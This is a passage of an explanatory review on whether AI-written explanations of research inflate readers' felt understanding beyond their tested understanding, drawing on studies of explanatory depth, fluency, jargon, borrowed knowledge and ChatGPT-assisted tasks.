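# Illusions of understanding from AI-written explanations of research

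## What is an illusion of understanding, and how is it measured?

A person has an illusion of understanding when they think they understand something better than they do. Psychologists have studied this mostly with everyday objects such as zippers and locks. It also matters for research, because language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, now write many of the summaries, answers and papers from which people learn about new results. An AI-written explanation is a text by a language model that describes a research result and explains why it holds. After reading a clear explanation, a person can feel sure they understand the result and still be unable to use it.

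Suppose someone has just read a paper on detecting when language models lie. The method trains a small classifier on the model's internal activity, and according to the abstract, the classifier flags 95% of lies. The reader found the paper easy to follow and can repeat all this. Then a colleague asks when the method would fail. For example, would the classifier also flag a model that is only repeating a common mistake, or miss a kind of lie that wasn't in the training examples? The reader doesn't know, and hadn't noticed this until the colleague asked.

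### Belief, trust and two kinds of understanding

That reader's belief, trust, felt understanding and tested understanding can each occur without the others. Belief is accepting that the classifier flags 95% of lies. Trust is relying on a source, such as the laboratory, the journal or the language model that wrote the summary, to supply accurate information. Messeri and Crockett (2024) call this epistemic trust in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*. Felt understanding is how well readers say they understand the result, usually as a rating. Tested understanding is how well they answer questions that require them to explain, apply or criticise the result. An illusion of understanding is felt understanding that exceeds tested understanding.

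Someone can understand the lie detector thoroughly and still think that the 95% came from a lucky choice of examples. Someone else can trust the laboratory and accept the figure while knowing that they don't understand the method. Neither has an illusion of understanding. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009), a chapter in the philosophy of science, makes the same distinction between understanding and the sense of understanding, and argues that scientists may confuse the two as readily as anyone else.

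*Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil, 2026) retells a good example involving Isaac Newton. In the 1690s, someone asked Newton which of three dice outcomes was the most probable. He calculated the right answer, but the reason he then gave in words was wrong and would have produced wrong answers to slight variants of the problem. Only a changed version of the problem exposes this fault, which is a reason to test understanding with new cases instead of recall.

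Shiffrin and colleagues set a very high standard for understanding that is free of illusion. They hold that understanding is rarely if ever complete and that scientists mostly believe they understand more than they do, even about something as ordinary as linear regression. Their essay lists nine overlapping forms of illusion. In one, the person receiving an explanation believes that the explainer understands the matter well and that the explanation is correct and complete. Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, agrees that explanations are always incomplete but questions whether this is enough to show that scientists in general are under an illusion. In Heck's view, scientists who treat every explanation as provisional and open to refutation stay aware of its limits.

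Heck seems right that an illusion of understanding requires a false belief, and that a gap in knowledge is not enough. A reader who says "I know what the classifier does, but I couldn't tell you when it breaks" has a gap but no illusion. "Understanding the paper" is therefore too vague to measure. Researchers need to specify what the reader should be able to do, then compare how well the reader expects to do it with how well they do it.

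### Rate, explain, rate again

In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published the standard procedure for measuring illusions of understanding. They found that people overrate how well they can explain how something works, and that this becomes clear when they try. They called the effect the illusion of explanatory depth.

Participants first learned to rate their understanding on a 7-point scale. Wilson, in *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, describes the training example, a crossbow, with sample explanations that illustrated low (1), middling (4) and high (7) understanding. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, participants then rated how well they understood how 48 items worked, including a can opener and a zipper. Next, they wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of four of the items and answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism.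 *Knowing the limits of one's understanding* (Mills and Keil, 2004) gives the example of asking how to pick a cylinder lock. Finally, participants read an expert's explanation. They rated their understanding again during these steps, and in one of the ratings they reassessed their earlier understanding in light of the expert's explanation.

Ratings fell after people tried to explain, and Rozenblit and Keil used the size of the drop to measure the illusion. The drop was clear for devices and natural phenomena. According to Silk-Eglit and Kurtz's (2011) summary in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, the illusion was absent for procedures, such as how to cook pasta, and much smaller for facts, such as national capitals, and narratives, such as film plots. This contrast between kinds of knowledge was important to the argument because if people were simply overconfident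 about everything, their ratings for capitals and recipes should have fallen as much.

Later studies have replicated the basic finding. In *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024) found the illusion for devices in three studies with a total of 607 people. They registered their hypotheses and analyses beforehand. Wilson lists studies that extend the finding to political policies, historical and economic questions, and mental disorders.

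The procedure is an imperfect fit for research papers because it begins with what people already suppose about familiar objects, before they have read anything. Someone who has just read an AI-written explanation is like a participant at the end of the procedure, who has read the expert's account and rates their understanding for the last time. In Silk-Eglit and Kurtz's version, which follows the original closely, participants answer no questions after that rating. So these experiments show that people overrate how well they can explain something before they have tried. Experiments with chatbots and their users more directly address how much people overrate their understanding of what they have just read.

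### What the drop measures

The main reason to doubt the method is that people also lower their ratings for items they never explained. *A Two-Effects Model of Explanation on Exposing the Illusion of Understanding* (Meyers, 2024), a doctoral thesis at the University of Waterloo, reports six preregistered experiments and one new analysis of existing data. After explaining how a helicopter or a zipper works, participants also lowered their ratings of how well they understood speedometers. If the drop reflected only what people had discovered about their knowledge of zippers, their speedometer ratings should not have changed.

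People who fail to explain how one thing works, such as a zipper, also lower their ratings of how well they understand other things, such as speedometers. Meyers had ChatGPT grade the written explanations and compared the grades with the first ratings. People whose explanation fell further short of their first rating lowered their rating of the explained item more, but the shortfall was not correlated with how much they lowered their ratings of the other items. Those lower ratings may well be more accurate, but if people were sensibly revising them because of the failure, a worse failure should have led to a larger drop. The grading is automatic and a missing correlation is weak evidence, but the result fits Meyers's conclusion that failing to explain something has two effects. It makes people see the gaps in their knowledge of that thing, and it makes them feel less knowledgeable about most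 other things.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a participant's rating for zippers falls from 5 to 3, while their rating for speedometers, which they did not explain, falls from 5 to 4. The classic reading is that the participant overrated their knowledge of zippers by two points. On the two-effects reading, one of those points may be a general loss of confidence, which leaves one for zippers. Even this subtraction is unreliable, because it assumes that the general effect is equally strong for both items. Wilson found that ratings fell more for unexplained devices than for explained ones, in which case the subtraction would give a negative number.

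Other results also make the drop hard to read as a pure measure of the illusion:

- Film plots did produce the illusion in the Waterloo experiments, against the 2002 finding, while common procedures again did not. When Meyers mixed common procedures into the list of items, the illusion vanished altogether, so the drop seems to depend partly on what else people are rating.
- In an earlier paper by Meyers and colleagues from 2023, which Wilson discusses, a control group only copied out an explanation. Their ratings fell too, though by less than those of people who had to produce one.
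- Meyers describes the effect of failing to explain as temporary. Wilson brought participants back after a week and found that it had partly lasted, even for devices that were completely new to them.

Wilson also raises the possibility of regression to the mean. An extreme first rating is partly error, so a second rating tends to land closer to the average. This would raise low ratings as well as lower high ones, so it cannot by itself lower the average across all items. It could lower the average if the items experimenters chose for explanation happened to be the ones people had rated highest.

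Another objection is that people may misunderstand the first rating question. When asked how well they understand a zipper, they may think of what it does and how to use it, and find out that the experimenter meant the mechanism only when they have to write an explanation. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz tested this on 83 students, who rated their understanding of 15 objects and then explained two of them, a zipper and a manual air pump. Some students got the original instructions, while others got instructions to rate how well they understood the physical and mechanical workings. The clearer wording shrank the drop in ratings by 0.60 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect. It removed the illusion for the air pump and reduced it for the zipper. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* makes the same point with the example of someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works. That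 person usually wants to know how to pair a phone with it, and would be puzzled by an answer about radio waves.

This objection does not make the illusion harmless. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* describes learners who assume that because they grasp what can be observed of a phenomenon, they also grasp the mechanism underneath. If people mistake the first kind of understanding for the second without noticing, they are wrong about how well they understand. But the objection does mean that people's ratings depend in good part on how the question is worded. Someone who rates their understanding of the lie-detection paper at 6 out of 7 may be accurately reporting that they know what the classifier is for. If researchers ask "how well do you understand this paper?" and then test readers on when the method fails, they will count that reader as deluded.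 It would be fairer to ask "how well could you explain when this method fails?"

All these problems arise because the drop compares two self-ratings, neither of which tests understanding. The second rating is probably more accurate, since the person has learned something in between, but the comparison doesn't guarantee that.

### Predicted scores and actual scores

Readers' ratings of their own understanding on a 7-point scale are hard to compare with their test scores because the two use different units. Researchers usually address this by asking readers to predict their test scores. The overconfidence gap is the predicted score minus the actual score.

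In an invented example, a reader studies a paper unaided, expects to get 75% of the questions about it right, and gets 50%. The reader then reads an AI-written explanation of the same paper, expects to get 90% on a second set of equally hard questions, and gets 60%.

| | Predicted score | Actual score | Overconfidence gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the AI-written explanation | 75% | 50% | 25 points |
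| After it | 90% | 60% | 30 points |

Comprehension rose by 10 points while the gap grew from 25 to 30, so the explanation taught the reader something but also made them overestimate their understanding by more. It would look like a success if a study reported only test scores, and a failure if it reported only the gap. Which figure matters more depends on what the reader does next. If this reader goes back to the methods section whenever they expect to score below 80%, they would have gone back before the explanation but will not now, although four in ten of their answers are wrong.

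The gap is an average, so it doesn't show whether a reader is more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones. Resolution measures how well confidence separates the two. Suppose two more readers each answer ten questions and get six right. Reader A states 60% confidence on every question. A's average confidence matches A's score, so the gap is zero, but A's ratings don't show which four answers are wrong. Reader B states 95% on the six correct answers and 45% on the four wrong ones. B's average confidence is 75%, a gap of 15 points. B has a larger gap than A but better resolution, because B's ratings show which answers to check.

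One way to measure resolution is to calculate how often a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. B scores 100%, while A scores 50%, which is what guessing would give.

These two measures also help explain why the drop in the classic procedure is unsatisfying. A general loss of confidence, of the kind Meyers found, can make people's confidence right on average without helping them find what they have misunderstood. If a humbling experience leads B to lower every confidence rating by 15 points, to 80% and 30%, the average becomes 60% and the gap is gone, but B's resolution is unchanged. A reader who had been 75% confident about everything would also lose the gap by dropping to 60%, and would still not know where the mistakes were. Psychologists use a related notion, metacognitive accuracy, which Wilson defines as the agreement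 between people's ratings of their understanding and their objective performance. Wilson cites an experiment in which feedback on that agreement improved it more than feedback on performance alone did, so it may respond to practice.

### Messeri and Crockett's argument about science

The best-known argument for worrying that AI could cause illusions of understanding is a March 2024 article in *Nature* by Messeri, an anthropologist, and Crockett, a psychologist. It is a Perspective, the journal's format for arguments, and reports no original experiment.

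They start by sorting scientists' hopes for AI into four roles. As Oracle, AI would search and summarise a literature too large to read, and suggest hypotheses. As Surrogate, it would stand in for data that are hard to collect, for instance by simulating human participants. As Quant, it would analyse datasets too big or complex for human minds. As Arbiter, it would review papers and predict which findings will replicate. An AI-written explanation of a research result falls mostly under the Oracle role.

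AI appeals to scientists in all four roles because it seems more productive and more objective than people. Messeri and Crockett argue that scientists will extend epistemic trust to it for this reason. They cite experiments in which people trusted AI more for tasks that seemed objective, required deliberation or involved a heavy workload, all of which describe research fairly well. Trust then also increases people's sense of their own understanding. In one experiment they cite, participants who learned that scientists understood a phenomenon well reported understanding it better themselves, without any basis. Other studies found that people who searched the internet for explanations overestimated their own knowledge, as did students who answered test questions with an AI's help.

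Messeri and Crockett distinguish three illusions that may follow. The first is the illusion of explanatory depth, which also appeared in the zipper experiments. A scientist has this illusion if they conclude that they understand a phenomenon because their model predicts it with 97% accuracy. The illusion of exploratory breadth affects scientists who believe they are exploring every testable hypothesis when they are exploring only those that AI tools are good at testing. The illusion of objectivity is the belief that AI tools have no standpoint, or can represent all standpoints, when they reflect those of their training data and developers. The last two arise as whole fields come to favour the questions and viewpoints that suit AI, which Messeri and Crockett compare to planting a single crop. Science might then enter a phase in which "we produce more but understand less".

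This argument is plausible, but some steps have better support than others. The experiments on borrowed understanding are real evidence about individuals, but most of those cited here concern other people's knowledge or internet search, not AI. Extending their results from online participants and students to working scientists is an analogy. Messeri and Crockett call for research on how expertise and stage of training affect a scientist's susceptibility. The illusions of breadth and objectivity are even harder to measure because they concern what a community believes about its own field, which no comprehension test given to one reader of one paper could detect. Only the illusion of explanatory depth can be measured directly by comparing a reader's predicted and actual scores.

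Messeri and Crockett's boldest claim is that more sophisticated models with fewer errors would not remove these illusions, and that more convincingly human-like tools might make them worse. Cruz (2026), in *Illusions of Understanding from Outsourcing Thinking to LLMs*, separates illusions that no researcher can escape from those that careful thought could prevent, and argues that handing research work to language models adds to the preventable ones. Unlike Messeri and Crockett, Cruz relies partly on the premise that language models cannot think. On Messeri and Crockett's account, a reader could get an accurate explanation from a very capable system and still overestimate how much they had learned from it. An experiment could test this for the illusion of explanatory depth by giving readers only AI-written explanations that experts had found to be correct, having them predict their scores,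 and then testing them on cases the explanations did not cover.

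## Why does a fluent explanation feel like understanding?

People can't directly see how well they understand something, so they rely on cues. One is how easy an explanation is to follow. Others have little to do with ease, such as technical vocabulary, a mention of the brain, or knowing that an expert has the answer. These cues have some value, because clear writers often know their subject and experts use technical terms. But each cue can make people feel they understand more without improving their test results. Most of the experiments on this used students or online volunteers as readers, and texts or talks written by people.

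### Smooth and halting lecturers

Processing fluency is how easy a text or talk feels to take in. That feeling is a sensible guide to how well people understand the material when the ease comes from what they already know, but it misleads them when the ease comes from the presentation.

In 2013, Shana Carpenter and colleagues showed students a short video of a lecturer explaining the genetics of calico cats. One group saw the lecturer stand upright, keep eye contact and speak smoothly without notes. The other group saw the same lecturer slump, look away and read the same explanation haltingly. The students then predicted how much they would recall. Those who had watched the smooth lecture expected to recall about half, and those who had watched the halting one about a quarter. Both groups actually recalled roughly a quarter, so only the students who had watched the smooth lecture were overconfident,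 by more than 20 points.

A short clip about cats is very different from a research paper, and results with longer lectures are mixed. Carpenter, Mickes and colleagues used a 22-minute lecture in *The effect of instructor fluency on students’ perceptions of instructors*. Students rated the fluent lecturer more highly, but they did not reliably learn more and were not more confident overall. Toftness, Carpenter and colleagues used a lecture of about half an hour in *Instructor fluency leads to higher confidence in learning, but not better learning*, and again found that fluency raised confidence without improving learning. Across these experiments, polished delivery did little for learning and only sometimes inflated confidence. The experiments tested memory for what the lecturer had said, so they don't show whether students could have applied the explanation to a new case.

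If ease makes people overconfident, making a text harder to read might help. Diemand-Yauman, Oppenheimer and Vaughan reported in 2011 that students remembered more when their material was in a slightly hard-to-read font, in the laboratory and in high-school classes. They thought the extra effort made people process the text more deeply. Later attempts to find this benefit mostly failed. Rummer, Schweppe and Schwede (2016) repeated the laboratory experiment and found no benefit. Xie, Zhou and Liu (2018) combined 25 articles with about 3,100 participants and found that hard-to-read text had practically no average effect on recall or on applying the material to new problems. Readers did take longer with the harder text and expect to remember less of it.

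An ugly font can therefore shrink the overconfidence gap without teaching people anything. Meyers similarly found that people lost confidence in general after failing to explain a zipper. Improve with Metacognition's *Does Processing Fluency Really Matter for Metacognition in Actual Learning Situations?* argues that contrived effects like the font's probably matter little when people study in earnest, and that researchers should instead look at how clearly someone presents the material. That seems right for AI-written explanations too, since their wording and organisation make them easy to follow.

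### Simple articles about complicated subjects

*Information Easiness Affects Non-experts' Evaluation of Scientific Claims* describes an early experiment by Lisa Scharrer and colleagues on how easy wording affects lay readers' judgments of hard subjects. The texts argued for causal claims about medical questions, using either many technical terms or familiar words in their place. The questions were equally hard in both versions, but after reading the easy version, readers agreed more with the claims, felt surer of their own verdict and felt less need to ask an expert. Psychologists call this the easiness effect.

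In 2017, Scharrer's group tested this with real articles from popular and expert magazines. The readers were 73 Germans with a range of educational backgrounds, according to Fradera's British Psychological Society article on the experiment. They too relied more on their own judgement after reading the popular articles than after the expert ones. Times Higher Education's *Public more likely to ignore experts if science is too easy* quotes the researchers' suggestion that simplified accounts may give "the impression of having already obtained a fairly complete picture". Chemistry World's *Research has opened the debate on science communication in the post-truth era* criticises the small sample.

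That is a fair complaint about the 2017 experiment, but other studies have found the same effect. *A new dimension of simplified science communication* (2025) reviews studies that found it in medicine, climate policy, technology and educational research, and among professional practitioners as well as students. The effect mostly persisted when researchers attributed the text to a source with little credibility or added a warning. In a 2021 experiment by Scharrer and colleagues, however, it appeared only when the claim agreed with what readers already believed. The 2025 paper also reports a new experiment, in which 179 people watched animated abstracts of studies. Plain-language versions made the studies seem more credible and made viewers more confident that they could evaluate them. Some viewers first watched a video meant to counteract the bias, but it made no difference.

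The two common explanations are that readers conclude a subject is simple because the text about it is simple, and that the feeling of ease itself makes them more confident. If the first were the only cause, telling readers that the subject is complex should remove the effect. Scharrer's group tried this in 2014 and it only partly worked, which suggests that the feeling of ease also raises confidence directly.

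These experiments mostly measure how much readers believe a claim and rely on their own judgment of it, so they don't establish an illusion of understanding by themselves. A plain text can also teach people more, in which case some of the extra confidence is justified. Scharrer and colleagues argue that reading one short article, however clear, doesn't make anyone competent to judge a disputed medical claim. This argument is convincing, but a test of how well readers can judge such claims would be better evidence.

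The easiness effect shows how a good summary can mislead. Someone who reads a plain account of the lie-detection paper may be right that they understand every sentence, but wrong to conclude that they could now judge the paper. The summary may have been easy because it left out how the training examples were chosen, which a critic would need to know.

### A sentence about the brain

Some additions to a text make people like it better without making it clearer or more informative. In *The seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* (2008), Deena Weisberg, Frank Keil and colleagues gave people short descriptions of psychological findings, each with an explanation. One finding was the "curse of knowledge", which is that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it too. The good explanation was that people have trouble switching to someone else's point of view. The bad one only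 restated the finding, saying that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know. Some participants also read that, according to brain scans, the curse happens because of frontal-lobe circuitry involved in self-knowledge, which adds nothing to either explanation.

*Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) summarises the results. The irrelevant brain sentence raised the ratings of bad explanations among 81 novices and 22 students in a neuroscience class. It did not raise them among 48 neuroscience experts, who found good explanations less satisfying with the sentence than without it. All three groups still preferred good explanations to bad ones overall.

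Many later experiments found the effect too. Väth and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Bennett and McLaughlin, covering 60 experiments and about 13,800 people, that found a mild effect on lay readers. Väth and colleagues' own results were more mixed. Over several years, 887 biology and biochemistry students at Göttingen rated explanations of the curse of knowledge in class, on a scale from −2 to 2. The good explanation averaged 0.83 without the brain sentence and 0.28 with it, while the bad one stayed near zero either way. In a preregistered online study, 430 people rated explanations of 18 findings. The brain sentences raised ratings among less expert readers, and the effect shrank as expertise rose. But ratings varied about as much between findings as between good and bad explanations, so an experiment that uses a single finding, as the classroom one did, can easily give an unusual result.

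A brain image seems to influence readers much less than a sentence about the brain does. Michael et al. (2013) repeated an earlier experiment in which people agreed more with a news article's conclusion when a brain image accompanied it. With data from nearly 2,000 people, the estimated effect was tiny and could have been zero. Michael et al. also mention an experiment by Eriksson in which adding meaningless mathematics to research abstracts improved people's opinion of them. That is closer to what readers of AI-written papers might encounter.

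The reason irrelevant detail works is less clear. Neuroscience has prestige, and people may also prefer explanations that refer to something smaller or more basic. Length could contribute too, since irrelevant detail makes an explanation longer. In *Deconstructing the Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, a 2015 follow-up by Weisberg and two colleagues, 322 people found longer explanations more satisfying. But Väth and colleagues point to several experiments in which length alone did not account for the effect. According to *People’s explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena*, people also like explanations that include more causes, and explanations that add an empty label for the thing being explained.

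### How jargon fills a gap

Empty labels are often technical terms. In *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, Cruz and Lombrozo (2025) ran nine preregistered experiments with 6,698 people to find out why such terms satisfy readers who don't understand them.

One of Cruz and Lombrozo's questions was why some candy gives off sparks when crushed. Their circular explanation said only that crushing candy can result in visible light. A second version added jargon about colliding "charged leptons", and a third used the jargon in place of some of the ordinary words. In their complete explanations, crushing hard sugar produces static electricity. When the static discharges, the sugar absorbs the energy and re-emits it as visible light. They also wrote partial explanations, which fell between the circular and complete ones. Readers rated how satisfying and how comprehensible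 each explanation was, from 1 to 7. The table shows the change in rating compared with the same explanation without jargon.

| Explanation | Satisfaction, jargon added | Satisfaction, jargon substituted | Comprehensibility, jargon added | Comprehensibility, jargon substituted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circular | +0.68 | +0.40 | −0.10* | −0.48 |
| Partial | −0.02* | −0.31 | −0.60 | −0.94 |
| Complete | −0.08* | −0.39 | −0.55 | −0.83 |

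*Too small to tell apart from zero.

Jargon made explanations more satisfying only when they were circular. In other explanations, it either made no difference or made them less satisfying. It never made a text easier to understand. When jargon replaced ordinary words in a circular explanation, people were more satisfied with the text even though they said it was harder to follow.

Cruz and Lombrozo propose that lay readers notice when a circular explanation is missing something, but assume that a technical term supplies the missing part. In line with this, people said that circular explanations had fewer gaps when they contained jargon. The effect occurred even with invented words such as "dryholysis", which can't have taught anyone any chemistry, so the extra satisfaction didn't come from knowledge.

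If readers are satisfied because they overlook a gap, pointing them to the gap should make them less satisfied. Cruz and Lombrozo tried this in two ways:

- After rating an explanation, some readers tried to answer a follow-up question, which required information that only the complete explanations contained. They then rated the explanation again. For circular explanations, the advantage of jargon in satisfaction fell from about 0.95 points to about 0.55.
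- In another experiment, 512 people read circular explanations and then wrote their own. The advantage fell from about 1.1 points to about 0.5. Readers became less satisfied with the explanations that contained jargon, and slightly more satisfied with those that did not.

Both exercises removed roughly half of the effect. That is a good result for a minute's work that gave readers no new information about the phenomenon, but readers who have done the exercise are still too easily satisfied.

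The people who wrote explanations also predicted how good someone else would think theirs was, and 421 new participants then rated a selection of them. Cruz and Lombrozo had expected people who had read jargon to overrate their own explanations, but people underrated them whether or not they had read jargon. In an exploratory analysis, they found a pattern that looked more like poor resolution than an overconfidence gap. About 78% of the explanations that people wrote after reading jargon left the jargon out. Among the writers of these, the correlation between predicted and actual ratings was only 0.06 for predictions made before writing and 0.16, still weak, for those made afterward. These readers were wrong about which of their explanations were good but were not too confident on average, so measuring only the overconfidence gap would not have revealed this.

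### Plain words and technical terms

Oddly, plain wording and jargon can both win readers over. Scharrer's readers were more confident after reading texts without technical terms, while Cruz and Lombrozo's were more satisfied with some texts that had them. *A new dimension of simplified science communication* describes a further conflict in some studies, where people found texts more credible if they had references and details of method, even though these made the texts look more difficult.

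Part of the answer is in the table. Readers prefer plain words when an explanation has content, and jargon helps only when there is little else to go on. The experiments also measured different things. Easy texts made people less inclined to consult an expert, while jargon made them more inclined to do so in several of Cruz and Lombrozo's experiments. A reader tends to finish a plain text feeling able to judge the subject, but a technical one thinking that somebody understands it.

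Suppose a summary of the lie-detection paper says, "The classifier works because honesty has a linear representation in the residual stream." (The residual stream is the running internal state that each layer of the model adds to.) The sentence is short and easy to read, and it seems to give a reason. But "has a linear representation" may mean little more than that a simple classifier can detect honesty, which is what the sentence was supposed to explain. A reader who doesn't know the term can't tell whether the explanation is circular.

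### Knowledge that belongs to someone else

In the jargon experiments, people may have been satisfied partly because they assumed an expert could fill in the details. Other experiments included no explanation, only an expert or a search engine.

Fisher describes nine experiments that he, Mariel Goddu and Frank Keil published in 2015. Typically, one group looked up answers to questions such as how a zipper works, while another group answered without the internet. Both groups then rated how well they could explain unrelated things, such as how tornadoes form, without looking anything up. The people who had searched gave themselves higher ratings, even when the search engine had returned nothing useful. Fisher concludes that people count information they can find online as part of what they know.

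Attempts to repeat this have had mixed results. *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability* (Eliseev and Marsh, 2023) found the effect in four experiments. People who searched for explanations rated their ability to explain higher than people who read the same explanations without searching. *Online Search Begets Online Search, but Not Always Inflated Metacognitive Judgments* (Bittner and Storm, 2021) found no conclusive evidence that searching changes how people rate their own knowledge. All of these are self-ratings, so they can't show how wrong anyone was. An experiment that the British Psychological Society describes comes closer to showing that. People who had used Google on one test expected to do better on a second test without it than people who hadn't used Google, but the two groups did equally well.

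Processing fluency may also contribute. Hamilton and Qi, in *Search Fluency Mistaken for Understanding*, found that people became more confident in their own knowledge when the internet made answers easier to retrieve. When a search returns the answer at once, people have little chance to notice that they didn't know it.

In *Your Understanding Is My Understanding* (2016), Steven Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb had participants read about made-up natural phenomena, such as a new kind of glowing rock or a weather system with helium rain. Some read that scientists understood the phenomenon, and others that scientists did not yet understand it. Neither group got an explanation, but the first group rated their own understanding higher. The effect disappeared when participants were told the scientists' explanation was secret. People's sense of understanding therefore seems to depend on whether they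 think they could get the explanation.

The effect is small. Brown University (2016), where Sloman worked, reported that ratings were generally low and that most people didn't feel they fully understood helium rain. The effect seems widespread, since Fullerton, Sloman and Chan found it in both China and the United States in *Evidence for a Community of Knowledge Across Culture*. The feeling is also partly justified, because people who can ask an expert are better off than people who can't, and for many purposes it is enough to know where to find an explanation. It becomes an illusion when readers mistake being able to find someone who can explain something for being able to explain it themselves.

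### Does this carry over to AI-written text?

Apart from borrowed knowledge, the cues in these experiments are features of the text or talk itself, so there is no obvious reason they would stop working when a language model writes the explanation. This is still an assumption, because readers who know that an AI wrote something may trust it more or less than they would a scientist, which could change how strongly a technical term or a smooth paragraph affects them.

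In 2024, David Markowitz had GPT-4, a language model, write plain summaries of journal articles and compared them with the summaries the journal had published. Readers of the AI's versions thought the scientists more credible and trustworthy, though less intelligent. The simpler wording also helped them understand the research, which is a useful corrective to the easiness studies. It would create an illusion of understanding only if readers' confidence rose more than their comprehension.

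Some evidence for borrowed knowledge also involves AI, including Messeri and Crockett's example of the students who answered test questions with an AI's help. Cruz and Lombrozo mention an experiment in which people felt they understood more merely because they expected that an algorithm could provide an explanation. Sloman and Rabb's finding about secrecy suggests that chatbots could make this worse, since they make explanations of nearly anything available. But this extrapolates from an experiment about helium rain, and the original effect was small.

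Cruz and Lombrozo suggest, but do not test, that language models may learn which features people respond to in explanations and so come to use jargon by default. Their own data suggest a narrower effect. Readers liked complete explanations no better with jargon, and sometimes less, so training a model on readers' satisfaction would encourage jargon only when the model had no real explanation to give. If that happened, technical terms would collect where an explanation was emptiest, and readers without the relevant expertise would be the least likely to notice.

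## Do AI explanations raise readers' confidence more than their comprehension?

A few experiments have measured both how well people thought they did with an AI's help and how well they actually did, with mixed results. Students who questioned a chatbot overrated themselves more than students who read the same text without one. People who solved logic problems with ChatGPT scored much higher than people working alone, but overrated themselves by about as much. In two other projects, people learned less with an AI than without it, and their own ratings were lower too. Most of the larger trials recorded only test scores, and some studies recorded only ratings.

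### The same text, with and without a chatbot

*Overconfidence without Understanding* reports an experiment with 102 university students, who answered four general-knowledge questions such as how zippers work. It follows the classic procedure for measuring the illusion of explanatory depth. Aslanov and Felmer (2025), in *Fulfilling Curiosity with AI*, their conference poster on the experiment, describe how they had ChatGPT write a detailed explanation for each question in advance. They then assigned the students at random to three groups:

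- The chatbot group put the questions to a customised ChatGPT, which replied with the prepared explanations.
- The same-text group read those explanations on a screen, without knowing where they came from.
- The control group had nothing to read.

All the students then rated, on a 7-point scale, how good an explanation they could give. Their ratings fell after they wrote one, most of all in the chatbot group, where the drop was 0.54 points larger than in the same-text group and 0.90 points larger than in the control group. The chatbot group also wrote shorter and less accurate explanations than the same-text group.

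The same-text group read the same prepared explanations that the chatbot group received, so the wording, length and quality of the text can't explain why their results diverged. That leaves the effect of getting the text through a chatbot. But the chatbot group both asked for the explanations and knew that an AI was supplying them, either or both of which could have made the difference. Adding a group that reads the text under ChatGPT's name would separate these two effects.

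The comparison between the same-text group and students who had read nothing matters more for people who read AI-written papers. By subtraction, the same-text group's ratings fell about 0.36 points further. With roughly 34 people in each group, a difference that small could well be due to chance. The experiment therefore gives some evidence that chatbots enlarge the illusion of understanding, but very little evidence that reading an AI-written text does.

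A larger drop in self-ratings also doesn't necessarily mean that the chatbot group started out more confident. They may have rated themselves lower the second time because they had written worse explanations and could see it. In either case they expected to explain more than they could, but perhaps because they had read the answers less carefully rather than because the chatbot had flattered them.

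### Higher scores and the same overestimate

In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) gave participants 20 logical reasoning problems from the US Law School Admission Test. The problems appeared on screen beside ChatGPT, and participants had to send it at least one prompt per problem. After finishing, they estimated how many problems they had got right.

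The first study had no control group, so the researchers compared its participants with 3,543 people who had taken the same test unaided in earlier research. The second study added a group without AI and promised everyone a small bonus for an accurate estimate.

| | Actual score (of 20) | Estimated score | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With ChatGPT, first study (246 people) | 12.98 | 16.50 | 3.52 |
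| With ChatGPT, second study (245 people) | 13.31 | 17.13 | 3.82 |
| Without AI, second study (207 people) | 9.71 | 13.62 | 3.91 |

People without AI overestimated their scores just as much as people with it. In the second study, people who had ChatGPT's help scored 3.6 points higher on the test and estimated their scores 3.5 points higher. Accounts of this research still tend to blame AI for the overestimate. Dolan (2025), in *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence*, writes that ChatGPT's help seems to have created an "illusion of competence". Koch (2026), in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, a review of research on AI and self-assessment, describes the gap between people's estimates and their performance as widening with AI.

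AI may still have made people somewhat more overconfident. Estimates could not exceed 20 right answers, so people who scored 13 had less room to overestimate than people who scored 10. Fernandes and colleagues used a statistical model that allows for this ceiling and found a stronger bias among the AI users of the first study than among the 3,543 unaided people. In the second study, the researchers excluded 43 of the 250 people without AI but only 5 of the 250 with it, mostly for finishing too fast. If hasty people estimate their scores differently, the two remaining groups are not quite comparable.

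The participants' confidence was also a poor guide to which answers were wrong. In the first study, people were on average 82% confident in their right answers and 77% confident in their wrong ones. Their resolution, a measure of how well confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, averaged about 62%, where guessing would give 50%. For 36 of the 246 people, it was 50% or lower.

Participants seem to have overrated ChatGPT about as much as they overrated themselves. Those in the first study guessed that it would have solved 17.7 of the 20 problems alone, but it averaged 13.65 over 100 runs. Asked how they had used it, 59% described relying on it heavily, such as by pasting in the question and accepting the reply. HIIT's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* adds that most users rarely sent more than one prompt per question. People who work like this may never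 have felt that they understood the logic. They may have trusted ChatGPT too much, which is a different mistake from an illusion of understanding and calls for a different remedy.

Two experiments in Koch's review also suggest that people's confidence can depend on the AI rather than on how well they understand the problem. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made 301 participants more confident in an AI's answers without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. Li and colleagues found that people's confidence in their own judgments followed the confidence an AI expressed, and that this persisted after the AI was gone.

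The scores in the logic experiment don't purely measure understanding either, because participants had ChatGPT open the whole time. Someone who copied 14 correct answers would get 14 points but might not be able to explain any of them. The experiment therefore measures how well people judge what they produce with an AI, not what they would be able to do afterwards.

### When people notice that they learned less

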